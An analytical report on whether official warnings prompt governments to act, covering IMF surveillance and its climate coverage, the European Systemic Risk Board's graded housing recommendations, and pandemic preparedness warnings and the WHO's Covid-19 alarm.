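The evaluation of the crisis years found that IMF staff had censored themselves when writing about powerful members. More recent evidence is mixed. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the fund openly criticised the US tax cuts of 2017 and Britain's budget plans of 2022, because both could harm other countries. It said much less about the danger that rich countries would spend too much during the pandemic.

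The IMF's 2026 reports on the United States and China were blunt too. It called US tariffs a "negative supply shock", criticised the country's debt, and estimated that China's currency might be undervalued by 12 to 21 percent. But Mühleisen, a former IMF official, points out that none of these findings appeared in the managing director's main speech before the spring meetings or in the *World Economic Outlook*. He also argues that staff still tend to soften their reviews of large economies before publication. On this evidence, a powerful member can't keep criticism out of the IMF's reports, but the criticism may stay in country reports that few people read.

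Climate change is a more direct test. In *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office used language models to find country reports with at least five passages on climate that went beyond a passing mention. Almost 80 percent of reports met that standard in 2022. The share fell slightly over the next two years, then dropped below 50 percent in 2025.

The IMF's evaluators say that staff had less incentive to cover climate because "some capitals" had made it a lower priority, the IMF's leadership was sending weaker signals about it, and management wanted shorter, narrower reports. They do not single out the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, although US pressure is the obvious explanation and the timing fits. The Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) describes the current US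 administration as increasingly hostile to climate action. When the IMF's Board discussed the evaluation, most Directors wanted the fund to keep supporting climate work, and only a few questioned whether it had crowded out the fund's main tasks.

The drive for narrower reports probably does not fully explain the fall in climate coverage. Government budgets are central to the IMF's work, so if the aim was to concentrate on that work, climate coverage tied to budgets should have fallen least. Instead, the share of reports with substantial coverage of that kind fell from about 53 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025. The share that tied climate to structural policies fell by a similar proportion, from 32 to 19 percent.

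The three causes may overlap, because management could have narrowed the reports partly to placate the United States. One check would be to compare countries whose governments still wanted climate advice with those whose governments had lost interest. If coverage fell equally in both, the cause would be at headquarters. US pressure seems likely to have contributed to the fall, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it was the main cause.

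The earlier rise was also more than a response to need. Member countries had asked for more on climate, but staff also told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that they had felt pressure from inside the institution to mention it. The IMF's choice of warnings therefore depends partly on what staff think their superiors want to read, which can change within a year.

### The 2026 review

The next Comprehensive Surveillance Review was a chance to deal with these problems. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) notes that the review followed criticism from the fund's largest shareholder, although the IMF holds such reviews periodically anyway. McIntire's *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro* (2026), an open letter to the fund's new chief economist, says the Executive Board concluded the review on 17 September 2026.

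Two months earlier, Christian Mumssen, the IMF's strategy director, had described where the review was heading. The outline of his speech published by the IMF (2026) puts economic stability first and does not mention candour. It calls for advice better fitted to each country and for more use of scenarios, so that a government would know what the IMF recommends if oil prices doubled as well as if the forecast came true. Such conditional advice could make warnings more useful, because the IMF could recommend preparing for a crisis without having to predict one.

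Mühleisen had proposed three changes in May that would have addressed it. Reports on the largest economies would include a section on the harm their policies do to other countries, and the IMF's global publications would have to cite that section. The managing director would name countries more often in public. The fund would also regularly survey its staff on whether their messages had reached the Board without being weakened. It is not clear whether the finished review adopted any of these changes. Outsiders could check the first two by reading the IMF's publications and speeches, but they could learn the results of a staff survey only if the fund released them.

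## European warnings about housing debt that require a reply

Governments do not have to explain how they responded to the IMF's regular advice. The European Union has a stricter rule for risks to its financial system. At the end of 2010, after the financial crisis, it set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), and those who receive the board's recommendations must act on them or explain why they have not.

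The ESRB brings together the central banks and financial supervisors of every EU country, along with the European Central Bank (ECB), the European Commission and the EU's own supervisory agencies. It looks for systemic risks, which threaten the financial system as a whole rather than a single bank. It can issue warnings and recommendations. Neither is legally binding, but recommendations set deadlines.

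Its record is easiest to follow on mortgage debt. Families who borrow heavily against overpriced homes may default or cut their spending when prices fall or interest rates rise, which hurts banks and the wider economy. Dierick reports in *Residential and commercial real estate data markets and financial stability* that 12 of the 28 countries then in the EU had experienced a property-related financial crisis since the 1970s.

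### How act or explain works

The ESRB divides a housing recommendation to a country into separate items, each with a deadline. In December 2021, for example, it recommended that Germany cap the size of mortgages relative to the value of the homes. The German authorities had until 30 June 2023 to tell the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission what they had done, or to justify doing nothing.

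Countries reply on a template that the ESRB sends them. On its template, the Dutch central bank named the institution and official responsible, and could choose how confidential its answers should be (De Nederlandsche Bank, 2021). A small team of officials from national authorities then grades the replies. At least two of them examine each country, and none grades their own authority. The country can respond to the draft grades and send more evidence before the ESRB's General Board approves the report for publication.

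The ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 2 December 2021* (2024) explains how assessors grade each country's response. The country's action on an item counts for three-quarters of the grade, and the proportionality of the response to the risk and the country's reporting count for an eighth each. A country that acts scores between 0 and 1 on each of these, depending on how fully it complied. A country that does nothing scores 1 if the assessors find its explanation sufficient and 0 if they don't. An average of 0.90 or more makes a country "fully compliant", 0.65 or more "largely compliant" and 0.40 or more "partially compliant". Countries with poor grades get bad publicity but face no penalty.

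### Three rounds of warnings

The ESRB sent its first housing warnings in 2016, to eight countries: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In 2019 it decided that six of them had not done enough and sent them formal recommendations. It judged that Austria and the United Kingdom had adequate policies (ESRB, 2019), but two years later it reversed its judgment on Austria and sent it a recommendation. By then the United Kingdom had left the EU, and all seven of the warned countries that stayed had received a recommendation.

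The second group, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland and Norway, did better. The ESRB also warned these countries in 2019 and asked them to report back within a year. Its recommendation to Germany, ESRB (2022), records what several of them did next. The Czech Republic passed a law allowing limits on mortgage borrowing, France capped mortgage payments as a share of income, and Iceland tightened its limits on loan size. At the end of 2020, Norway introduced a rule that in effect makes banks hold a minimum amount of capital against mortgages. Germany created a legal basis for collecting data on new home loans, which counts only as a new process on the five-level scale. It was the only one of the five to receive a recommendation.

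The ESRB decided on the third round in December 2021 and announced it the following February (ESRB, 2022). The round consisted of the recommendations to Germany and Austria and new warnings to Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein and Slovakia, bringing the totals to 18 warnings and eight recommendations. The ESRB has graded all eight countries that received a recommendation.

| Country | Warned | Recommendation | Latest grade | Recommended steps not taken |
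|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2016 | 2019 | Largely compliant | Acted, but its lending limits are not binding |
| Denmark | 2016 | 2019 | Partially compliant | Tighter lending limits; larger down payments |
| Finland | 2016 | 2019 | Fully compliant | Binding limits based on income (not graded) |
| Luxembourg | 2016 | 2019 | Fully compliant | Temporary non-binding limits (explanation accepted) |
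| Netherlands | 2016 | 2019 | Largely compliant | Lower cap on loans relative to home value |
| Sweden | 2016 | 2019 | Fully compliant | Tighter lending limits (explanation accepted) |
| Austria | 2016 | 2021 | Fully compliant | More bank capital against housing risk (explanation accepted) |
| Germany | 2019 | 2021 | Fully compliant | Caps on loans relative to home value and to income (explanations accepted) |

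*The grades cover actions up to October 2022 for the first six countries and up to June 2023 for Austria and Germany. Source: ESRB.*

The first six grades come from the ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023), the last of three assessments of those countries. Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden had improved since the second assessment, while Denmark had dropped from largely to partially compliant.

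Finland earned the top grade without adopting the binding limits based on borrowers' income that the ESRB had recommended. It had not passed the law that would allow them, so the assessors gave that item no weight, and Finland earned full marks on the only remaining item, a non-binding limit. Luxembourg had a better reason for skipping the temporary limits, since it was about to introduce binding ones, which took effect in January 2021.

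### Full marks for Germany and Austria

Germany and Austria did not take three of the six steps on which the ESRB graded them, yet both came out fully compliant.

| Recommended step | What the country did | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: cap loans relative to home value | Urged lenders to be careful | Inaction sufficiently explained | 0.97 |
| Germany: make banks hold more capital | Imposed two capital buffers | Fully compliant | 1.00 |
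| Germany: monitor debt, prices and lending | Collected data, with quality problems | Largely compliant | 0.78 |
| Germany: limit loans relative to income if needed | Urged lenders to be careful | Inaction sufficiently explained | 1.00 |
| Austria: set binding limits on borrowers | Set them from August 2022 | Fully compliant | 1.00 |
| Austria: make banks hold more capital against housing risk | No new housing measure | Inaction sufficiently explained | 1.00 |

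*Scores calculated from the ESRB's published grades and weights.*

Germany's overall score is 0.95 and Austria's is 1.00, the maximum. Germany scored lowest on monitoring, where it acted only partly, and higher on both items where it imposed no limit. Under this system, a country can score higher by giving a good explanation for not acting than by acting partly. If explained inaction earned nothing for content, Germany would score 0.58 and Austria 0.63, and both would be only partially compliant.

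That alternative would be too harsh, because circumstances change and a government may have good reasons not to follow 18-month-old advice. Austria argued that its new limits on borrowers were already reducing risky lending and that it had raised other capital requirements for its banks.

Germany's explanations were weaker. To show that a cap on loan size was unnecessary, its authorities relied on figures from a single mortgage broker, which showed the average new loan falling from 83 percent of the home's value in 2019 to 73 percent in the second half of 2022. But BaFin, the financial supervisor, had chosen to issue a public appeal instead of a cap in January 2022, so the latest figures could not have informed its choice. A survey also found that mortgage payments were taking a larger share of borrowers' income, but the assessors accepted inconsistent data as a reason not to set limits relative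 to income. The ESRB notes in the same report that its 2023 review had found German housing policy only partly adequate.

Explained inaction also makes the ESRB's general claims about compliance hard to interpret. Its annual report for 2025 describes a "high level of compliance", although for one recommendation the ESRB had classed many addressees as having sufficiently explained their inaction. Dierick, who works in the ESRB's secretariat, earlier described a "very high compliance rate" in practice.

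The eight countries' latest grades cover 24 housing items, one of which the ESRB could not assess. Countries took at least some action on 15 of the other 23, or 65 percent. Including the five items for which the ESRB accepted an explanation raises the figure to 87 percent. The ESRB counts one more action among the first six countries, but Denmark reported no new measures on two of its items. The ESRB publishes the grade for each item, so anyone can make the same calculation, but few people will read beyond the headline.

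The grades can also go out of date. Austria's binding limits have since expired, and in June 2025 its supervisor, the FMA, issued a circular that keeps the same numbers: loans of at most 90 percent of the property's value, payments of at most 40 percent of income and terms of at most 35 years (FMA 2025). But the FMA states that the circular "does not constitute a legal regulation", and the ESRB had recommended binding rules. The ESRB graded Belgium's non-binding limits "largely compliant" on a similar item. If it treated Austria the same way and still accepted Austria's explanation about bank capital, Austria would score 0.91 and remain fully compliant.

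Germany and Austria were due to send a second round of replies by 30 June 2025. Germany's reply was to cover a recommendation that it create the legal power to limit mortgages relative to income. In its annual report, the ESRB lists the assessments it completed up to March 2026 and those it expected to carry out during 2026, and neither list includes an assessment of these replies.

### Whether the duty to reply led to action

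The timing is consistent with some influence. Belgium's central bank published its lending limits in October 2019, four months after the ESRB adopted its recommendation. Germany and Austria announced new measures within about ten weeks of the ESRB's recommendations to them. The German and Austrian measures came so quickly, however, that officials had probably been preparing at least some of them already.

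House prices were rising quickly across much of Europe. National authorities could see this trend as well as the ESRB, which was worried by it, so they had reason to act without a warning, and some did. In 2019 the ESRB listed Estonia, Ireland, Malta and Portugal among the countries that had housing risks but adequate policies, and it had not warned any of them.

Some of the actions that earned good grades also followed existing national plans. Denmark and Sweden raised their banks' countercyclical buffer in line with their own strategies for its normal level. Sweden received full marks for housing reforms that began in 2016, three years before the recommendation. The assessors were stricter with Denmark, which cited its lending rules from 2014 to 2018 to explain why it had not tightened the rules further. The assessors replied that the ESRB had found the risks too high with those rules already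 in place.

The ESRB's membership makes it harder to tell whether its recommendations cause countries to act. National central bankers sit on the board that issues the recommendations, so a recommendation to a country may contain what its central bank already wanted. It could still make a difference by giving the central bank outside support in an argument with its government. Dierick lists the board's composition among the reasons for high compliance, along with publication and the duty to reply.

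If countries' response depends on central banks' support, they should follow the advice more often on subjects that central banks and supervisors control. The grades fit that pattern, since countries acted on four of the five items about bank capital but only four of the 11 graded items about limits on borrowers. In the Netherlands, the central bank made banks hold more capital against mortgages, while the government refused to lower the cap on loan size. However, politics could produce the same pattern without any influence from the ESRB, because voters notice a limit on their own mortgage far more than a rule about bank capital.

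Finland and Sweden are the best evidence that the grading itself had an effect. The 2021 assessment graded Finland only partially compliant because its supervisor had urged lenders to be careful without setting a limit. After discussing the draft grade with the assessors, the supervisor said it would probably recommend a limit in the first half of 2022. In FIN-FSA's *The European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations to EU countries*, it also said it would specify which types of loans called for restraint. Its recommendation that lenders keep most borrowers' payments below 60 percent of their income, calculated at an interest rate of at least 6 percent, took effect in January 2023. Rising household debt was also pushing the supervisor towards a limit, so the grade may only have sped up the decision. Sweden's supervisor stepped up its collection of data on borrowers after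 the assessors criticised how rarely it did this.

The duty to reply achieved much less in Denmark, where household debt stood at 241 percent of income in 2021, the highest in Europe. The Danish authorities missed the deadline, citing an election and a caretaker government, and sent nothing more when the assessors raised the matter in March 2023. Given a last chance, they said they had adopted no new lending limits and pointed to a fall in house prices. That fall had begun only after the period under review, and the assessors rejected the explanation.

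The Dutch government explained itself, but the assessors were not satisfied. It had lowered the cap on mortgages from 106 to 100 percent of a home's value in 2018, and the coalition parties had agreed not to lower it further because that would shut out first-time buyers. Dutch officials did not dispute the ESRB's view of the financial risk, but the government had put access to housing first. Because it had to reply, the government put that choice on record, but it did not change its policy.

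Nearly all of this evidence comes from the ESRB and the authorities it grades, and no independent study seems to have isolated the effect of the duty to reply. The assessors are also colleagues of the people they assess. The official named on the Dutch central bank's 2021 reply helped grade Germany and Austria in 2024. The 65 percent rate of action is close to the rate for the IMF's advice, which requires no reply, but the two bodies count action too differently for a reliable comparison.

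## Pandemic preparedness warnings from 2009 to 2019

In the decade before Covid-19, a series of expert panels warned governments that the world could not cope with a severe pandemic. Like the ESRB, the panels usually said who should act and often by when. But governments did not have to reply, and for most of the decade nobody systematically checked what they had done.

### The 2011 review

A new strain of influenza, H1N1, emerged in April 2009 and reached several countries within days. The WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), its first since the current International Health Regulations took effect in 2007. In 2010 it convened a committee of outside experts, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, to review the response.

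The WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) called the world "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" and said tens of millions of people would be at risk of dying in one. The regulations gave countries until 2012 to build the capacity to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. Of the 194 countries bound by them, 128 answered a WHO questionnaire on their progress, and as few as 10 percent of those said they had fully built this capacity.

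The committee made 15 recommendations, each with a rough deadline and someone to lead the work. Eight were for the WHO. The committee asked governments to agree within a year on how to share flu viruses and vaccines. It also asked governments and the WHO to set up a reserve workforce of health experts and an emergency fund of at least $100 million within two years. The fund was the only recommendation with a dollar figure.

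The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members meet, urged governments to support all 15 of the committee's recommendations, according to the WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. This counts as an acknowledgement on the five-level scale. The Assembly also adopted a framework for sharing flu viruses and vaccines that month, but governments had been negotiating it for about five years, so the committee can at most have sped up its adoption. The emergency fund was not set up until 2015.

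### The charge that the WHO exaggerated H1N1

Most people who caught H1N1 did not need hospital treatment, and the committee also had to address accusations that the WHO had vastly overstated the danger. Certain vaccine contracts took effect once the WHO declared Phase 6, the top of its pandemic scale, and some critics claimed it had rushed the declaration to enrich the manufacturers. Nearly a year after the declaration, rich countries were disposing of surplus vaccine while poorer ones were still short of it, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response* describes.

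The committee answered that critics should judge the WHO's view of the pandemic's severity by what it knew in mid-2009. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, about five times later estimates of the toll. Countries had to order vaccine before anyone had better figures. The WHO had also spent years planning for H5N1, a bird flu that kills about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, so its plans assumed a deadly disease.

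The committee found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO, or had tried to. It concluded that the WHO had delayed declaring Phase 6 until the spread was undeniable. The review was not fully independent, because the WHO had convened the committee and WHO staff wrote its briefing notes. But the committee read internal documents, heard its witnesses in public and criticised the WHO for adding to the suspicion. The WHO had altered online documents without notice, including one that had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the WHO's official definition depended only on spread. It had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010, and several of them had declared potential conflicts of interest.

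The defence is convincing on the main charges. H1N1 met the WHO's definition of a pandemic, and nobody in mid-2009 could be confident that it would stay mild. But the alert system was badly designed, because Phase 6, which measured only how far a virus had spread, triggered purchases that made most sense for a deadly virus.

It is much harder to tell whether the dispute made later warnings less effective. Finance ministries that had paid for unused vaccine had a reason to doubt the next request, which could explain the four-year wait for the emergency fund. Complacency after a mild pandemic could explain the wait equally well, and many governments were also short of money after the financial crisis. Without evidence that ministers cited 2009 when they refused to pay, lasting damage from the dispute is only a plausible guess.

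### What the Ebola panels asked for

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016 caused about $53 billion in economic and social damage. Four panels then examined the WHO's performance, and *The Ebola Outbreak* compares their proposals.

In July 2015, a panel commissioned by the WHO issued recommendations, which PBS lists in *WHO 21 step program to tackle disease*. The United Nations reported the panel's complaint that the WHO had no core funds for emergencies and that less than a quarter of its programme budget came from members' compulsory contributions. The panel wanted members to consider, at their 2016 meetings, raising those contributions by 5 percent, and to pay immediately into a $100 million contingency fund.

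The panel also suggested an intermediate alert that the WHO could issue before an outbreak justified declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The WHO (2015) welcomed the report and referred this idea to another review committee. In 2019, a different board was still asking for something similar.

The largest request came from a commission hosted by the US National Academy of Medicine. Its report, *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide, against expected pandemic losses of more than $60 billion a year. The commission acknowledged that such calculations are enormously uncertain. Because the average loss combines many quiet years with a few ruinous ones, a government could ignore the advice for a long time without seeing any harm.

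### What governments built and what they paid for

Governments and donors did a good deal after Ebola. The WHO opened a contingency fund in 2015 and set up a Health Emergencies Programme, which gave it a stronger role in running outbreak responses. It also began voluntary evaluations, in which outside experts assess a country's ability to handle outbreaks. In 2017 Germany, India, Japan, Norway, two foundations and the World Economic Forum founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for vaccines against epidemic diseases.

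The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) is the best account of how much progress had been made on pandemic preparedness before Covid-19. The WHO and the World Bank created the board in 2018 to monitor preparedness and press for more.

| Request | Who asked, and by when | Situation by September 2019 | Level of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on sharing flu viruses and vaccines | 2011 review, within a year | Adopted in May 2011, for pandemic flu only | Measure in force |
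| Emergency fund of $100 million | 2011 review, within two years; 2015 panel, immediately | Opened in 2015, depleted by 2019 | Measure in force, but short of money |
| A WHO fit to respond to emergencies | 2015 panel | Health Emergencies Programme running | Measure in force |
| Required capacities in every country | International Health Regulations, by 2012; 2011 review urged faster progress | About a third of countries had them | Measure in force in a minority of countries |
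| Extra $4.5 billion a year | 2016 commission | CEPI had raised $750 million in total | Commitment of money, far below the request |

*Levels assigned for this report. Only part of the $4.5 billion would have gone to vaccines, so CEPI's total is a rough comparison.*

By July 2019, 102 countries had completed a voluntary evaluation of their preparedness, 59 had written a national action plan and 51 had estimated what the plan would cost, but none had fully funded its plan. On the five-level scale, most of this work got no further than a new process.

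The contingency fund helped the WHO respond to 70 events in 48 countries before an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used it up. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board judged that a World Bank insurance scheme for pandemics was not working because the conditions for a payout were too strict. The WHO's finances had not improved either, as nearly 80 percent of its budget still came from voluntary payments.

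The timing suggests that the Ebola epidemic did more than the 2011 review to make governments act. They had the review's proposal for an emergency fund for four years and adopted it only after the epidemic. The review may still have shaped the fund, as earlier warnings may have shaped the banking reforms after 2008, because the target was still the $100 million proposed in 2011.

### The seven requests of September 2019

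The board published its report about three months before the world learned of Covid-19. It warned of "a very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5 percent of the world economy. Those figures came from scaling up the 1918 influenza pandemic to the modern world, and the board did not say how likely such an event was. But it specified who should act and what they should do, and set criteria to be met within a year.

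| Who should act | What the board asked for | Example of a test for September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | Regular domestic spending on preparedness | Evaluated countries have a costed plan and have started on it |
| G7, G20, G77 and regional bodies | Keep their funding promises | They monitor their own commitments |
| All countries | A senior coordinator and regular exercises | The 59 countries with plans have a coordinator |
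| Countries, donors and international institutions | Preparation for a lethal respiratory pandemic | Timelines for a universal flu vaccine and new antiviral drugs |
| IMF, World Bank and global funds | Include preparedness in their assessments and funding | IMF Article IV reports cover it |
| Aid donors and WHO members | More money for poor countries and the WHO | $100 million a year for the contingency fund |
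| United Nations | Clearer roles in an emergency | Two system-wide exercises |

Most of these tests required plans, timelines or monitoring, so a government could have passed the ones addressed to it and still reached only the third level of the scale.

The WHO raised its alarm over the new coronavirus in January 2020, eight months before the report's tests fell due, so it would be unfair to say the report was ignored. But many of its requests were much older. The board had reviewed the advice that panels gave after H1N1 and Ebola, and found that governments had carried out much of it poorly or not at all. In 2021 the board saw "scant evidence" that the world was learning the right lessons from Covid-19, according to SCMP's *Covid-19 lessons not being learned, says global body that predicted pandemic* (2021).

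### Testing the "cycle of panic and neglect"

The board blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments act when a threat is serious and forget about it once the danger passes. Incentives help explain this cycle. A minister who pays for laboratories spends the money now, while the benefit, an epidemic that never happens, may come years later. Much of that benefit also goes to other countries. The World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing* (2019) similarly argued that officials must learn not to neglect important things for urgent ones.

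The board estimated that most countries needed to spend only $1 to $2 per person per year, and cited returns of ten to one or more on investment in human and animal health systems. The estimates came largely from institutions that wanted more spending. Even if they are right, a return shared among many countries over several decades is a weak argument for spending from one country's annual budget.

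If the claim is correct, preparedness spending should jump after each outbreak and then fall. Nobody can check this properly, because governments rarely separate preparedness from other health spending. The contingency fund, the emergencies programme, the evaluations and CEPI all followed Ebola, which supports the "panic" half of the claim.

The evidence for "neglect" is mixed. Spending on research into neglected diseases, a loose proxy, rose by 7 percent between 2016 and 2017 to a ten-year high. CEPI was well funded three years after the epidemic. South Korea contained a second potential outbreak of MERS, another respiratory disease, in 2018, and the board credited political will and investment. But the contingency fund ran out of money, and the G7 promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build their capacities but did not monitor that promise.

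Many poor countries never received the money, so there was no funding to decline. The board expected that most of them, given their other needs, would not spend their limited World Bank aid on preparedness. A health minister who doesn't have enough midwives may be reasonable to spend the aid on them instead, and a stronger warning would not change that choice.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted Covid-19 outcomes

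In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and its partners published the Global Health Security Index. It rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, which is broadly what the panels had been asking countries to improve. The average score was 40.2. The United States scored highest, at 83.5, but went on to have one of the worst Covid-19 outbreaks in the rich world.

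An early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither the index nor the WHO's country evaluations predicted how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*. Twelve of the studies looked at deaths, and seven of those linked higher scores with higher mortality.

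That odd result arises because high-scoring countries tend to be rich, with older populations that were more vulnerable to the virus, and because they count their deaths more thoroughly. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023), Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) by the Covid-19 deaths it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate.

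After this correction, countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. Allowing for income, a country that scored 20 points higher had a death ratio about 0.84 lower, against a world average of 1.79. Scores from 2019 gave nearly the same result as those from 2021. But the relationship disappeared when the researchers replaced their main estimates of excess deaths with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. Whether the finding holds therefore depends on which model best estimates deaths in countries that counted them poorly. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index.

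*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers only 59 countries, all with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone. The index may therefore partly measure how developed a country is.

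Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, found that preparedness scores in 177 countries had no meaningful link to infection rates or to the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other. They calculated that, if trust was the cause, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40 percent of infections. It is far from certain that trust was the cause, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

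The studies compare different countries, so they cannot show how the United States would have fared with less preparation, or that laboratories and emergency plans are useless. They do suggest that the scores missed much of what mattered, including whether a government would use its capacities well. The board had already warned in 2019 that trust, which is harder to build than a laboratory, was eroding.

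The advice looks weakest on borders. The 2011 review recommended that the WHO press countries to justify travel restrictions stricter than it advised, and in some cases to reconsider them. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, the five jurisdictions with an explicit policy of keeping the virus out or eliminating it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, after adjustment for age. The others averaged about 167 excess deaths per 100,000 people. The group of five is very small, and islands can seal their borders much more easily. Still, a country that followed the panels' advice closely would have had little preparation for the strategy associated with the fewest deaths.

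## The WHO's alarm of January 2020 and the treaty that followed

The panels that warned about pandemics before 2020 gave governments years to prepare, but once a new coronavirus began spreading in the Chinese city of Wuhan, governments had only weeks. The WHO's formal way to warn them was to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

### How the WHO declares an emergency

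Under the International Health Regulations, a country must assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours of detecting it. If the outbreak could become an international emergency, the country must notify the WHO within another 24 hours. The WHO's director-general then seeks advice from a committee of outside experts, and the affected country can put its case to them. The director-general makes the final decision, based on whether the event is extraordinary, endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

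A declaration creates few duties. Clift (2020) notes in *Coronavirus* that it obliges countries to share information with the WHO. A country that restricts international travel or trade must also send the WHO a public health justification within 48 hours, according to *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*. Because the WHO's recommendations are not binding, no government has to trace contacts, buy masks or send money when the WHO declares an emergency.

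### The "lost month" of February 2020

*COVID-19*, a review published in May 2021 by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, is the fullest account of the alarm over the disease. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, co-chaired the panel.

| Date in 2020 | What the WHO did | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
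| 5 January | Officially alerted all governments | 44 cases in Wuhan |
| 22–23 January | Convened its expert committee, which split; no declaration | 830 cases and 25 deaths |
| 30 January | Declared a PHEIC | 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | Called the outbreak a pandemic | 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

*Source: Independent Panel.*

In its statement of 30 January, the committee warned governments about the virus and recommended a response. It said countries could still interrupt the spread if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. The Independent Panel called the following month, February, "a lost month". Most governments took no forceful action until March, when many already had widespread cases or hospitals that were filling up.

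To reach that verdict, its members built a day-by-day chronology from published studies, interviews, submissions from governments and internal WHO documents. They also reviewed the policies of 28 countries, chosen to represent different regions and the best, middling and worst death rates. This selection made it easy to see what the successful countries had in common, but they knew which ones had succeeded before they looked at what each government had done. They acknowledged that they were judging with hindsight.

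The review gives two reasons for the delay. Governments did not understand how serious the threat was or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less costly than acting while the danger remained uncertain. A clearer message might have helped a government that did not understand the threat, but it would have done little for one that understood and preferred to wait. The review does not establish which was more common.

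Data on government policies only partly support the idea of a lost month. *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level and timing* found that 80 of 148 governments had introduced some kind of restriction by 12 February. But these early measures were mild. *A year of living distantly* used an Oxford index that rates the strictness of each country's restrictions from 0 to 100. At the beginning of March, 90 percent of countries scored 25 or less. By the end of the month, 90 percent scored between 45 and 95. Many governments had therefore reached the top level of this report's scale, a measure in force, while doing far too little to stop the virus.

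The reviewers thought the WHO was also slow. In their view, the outbreak probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, and the WHO could have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people instead of waiting for proof. But declaring the emergency eight days earlier would have helped only if governments had used the time, and most made little use of the six weeks between the declaration and 11 March.

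### Whether the word "pandemic" did more

The regulations did not define "pandemic", and the WHO hesitated to use the word. Clift explains that officials feared governments would take it to mean that containment had failed and stop trying. When Tedros finally used it, he complained of "alarming levels of inaction" and insisted that countries could still change the outcome.

At least 16 countries, including France, Germany and Spain, announced lockdowns within a week of the WHO's announcement. US President Donald Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March and mentioned the announcement in passing. Clift finds it hard to believe that the announcement had no effect, but concedes that nobody can prove it did. Italy had already locked down the whole country on 9 March, and governments could see the virus spreading for themselves.

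Most countries had recorded no Covid-19 deaths when they imposed strict measures that month, so local conditions can't explain the timing. But governments may have been copying one another as much as listening to the WHO. Italy's lockdown looks like the stronger influence, because it showed other European governments both the danger and a way to respond. The word "pandemic" may have brought some decisions forward by a few days.

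*The global viralization of policies*, a study of 172 countries, appears to give the January declaration much more credit, but the spread of the virus could also explain its results. It estimates that countries were 42 times more likely to close their schools ten days after the declaration than seven days after it, but also 28 times more likely to report their first case. The study doesn't compare these results with what would have happened if the WHO had stayed silent.

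### Countries that acted early

Six governments, mainly in Asia and including those of Singapore and Japan, introduced their first restrictions before 13 January. The PHEIC declaration came more than two weeks later, so it cannot have prompted those decisions. The WHO's notice of 5 January may have contributed, but every other government received it too.

Experience of earlier epidemics is a better explanation. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the worst-affected governments in east and south-east Asia set up clear chains of command for outbreaks and made new central agencies responsible for health protection. The Independent Panel reports that countries quickly adapted the plans they had made for SARS and MERS. Countries that had dealt with Ebola also used that experience to organise staff and work with communities, although Ebola spreads very differently from Covid-19.

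Japan and South Korea increased mask supplies and began educating the public at least 14 days before their third Covid-19 death, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*. The commentary also found that the countries with the most deaths per person had waited longer to impose restrictions. It notes exceptions, and its comparison does not account for how well governments enforced their rules.

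Proximity to China could also explain some of the early action. Thailand and Japan found the first two cases outside China, on 13 and 16 January, so their governments had more immediate reason to worry than most. New Zealand, which lies outside the region that SARS hit hardest, also pursued aggressive containment, so a government evidently did not need to have lived through SARS to take the threat seriously. On the whole, though, experience and proximity explain the early responses better than the WHO's alarm does. Officials who already knew what such an outbreak could do may also have taken the alarm more seriously.

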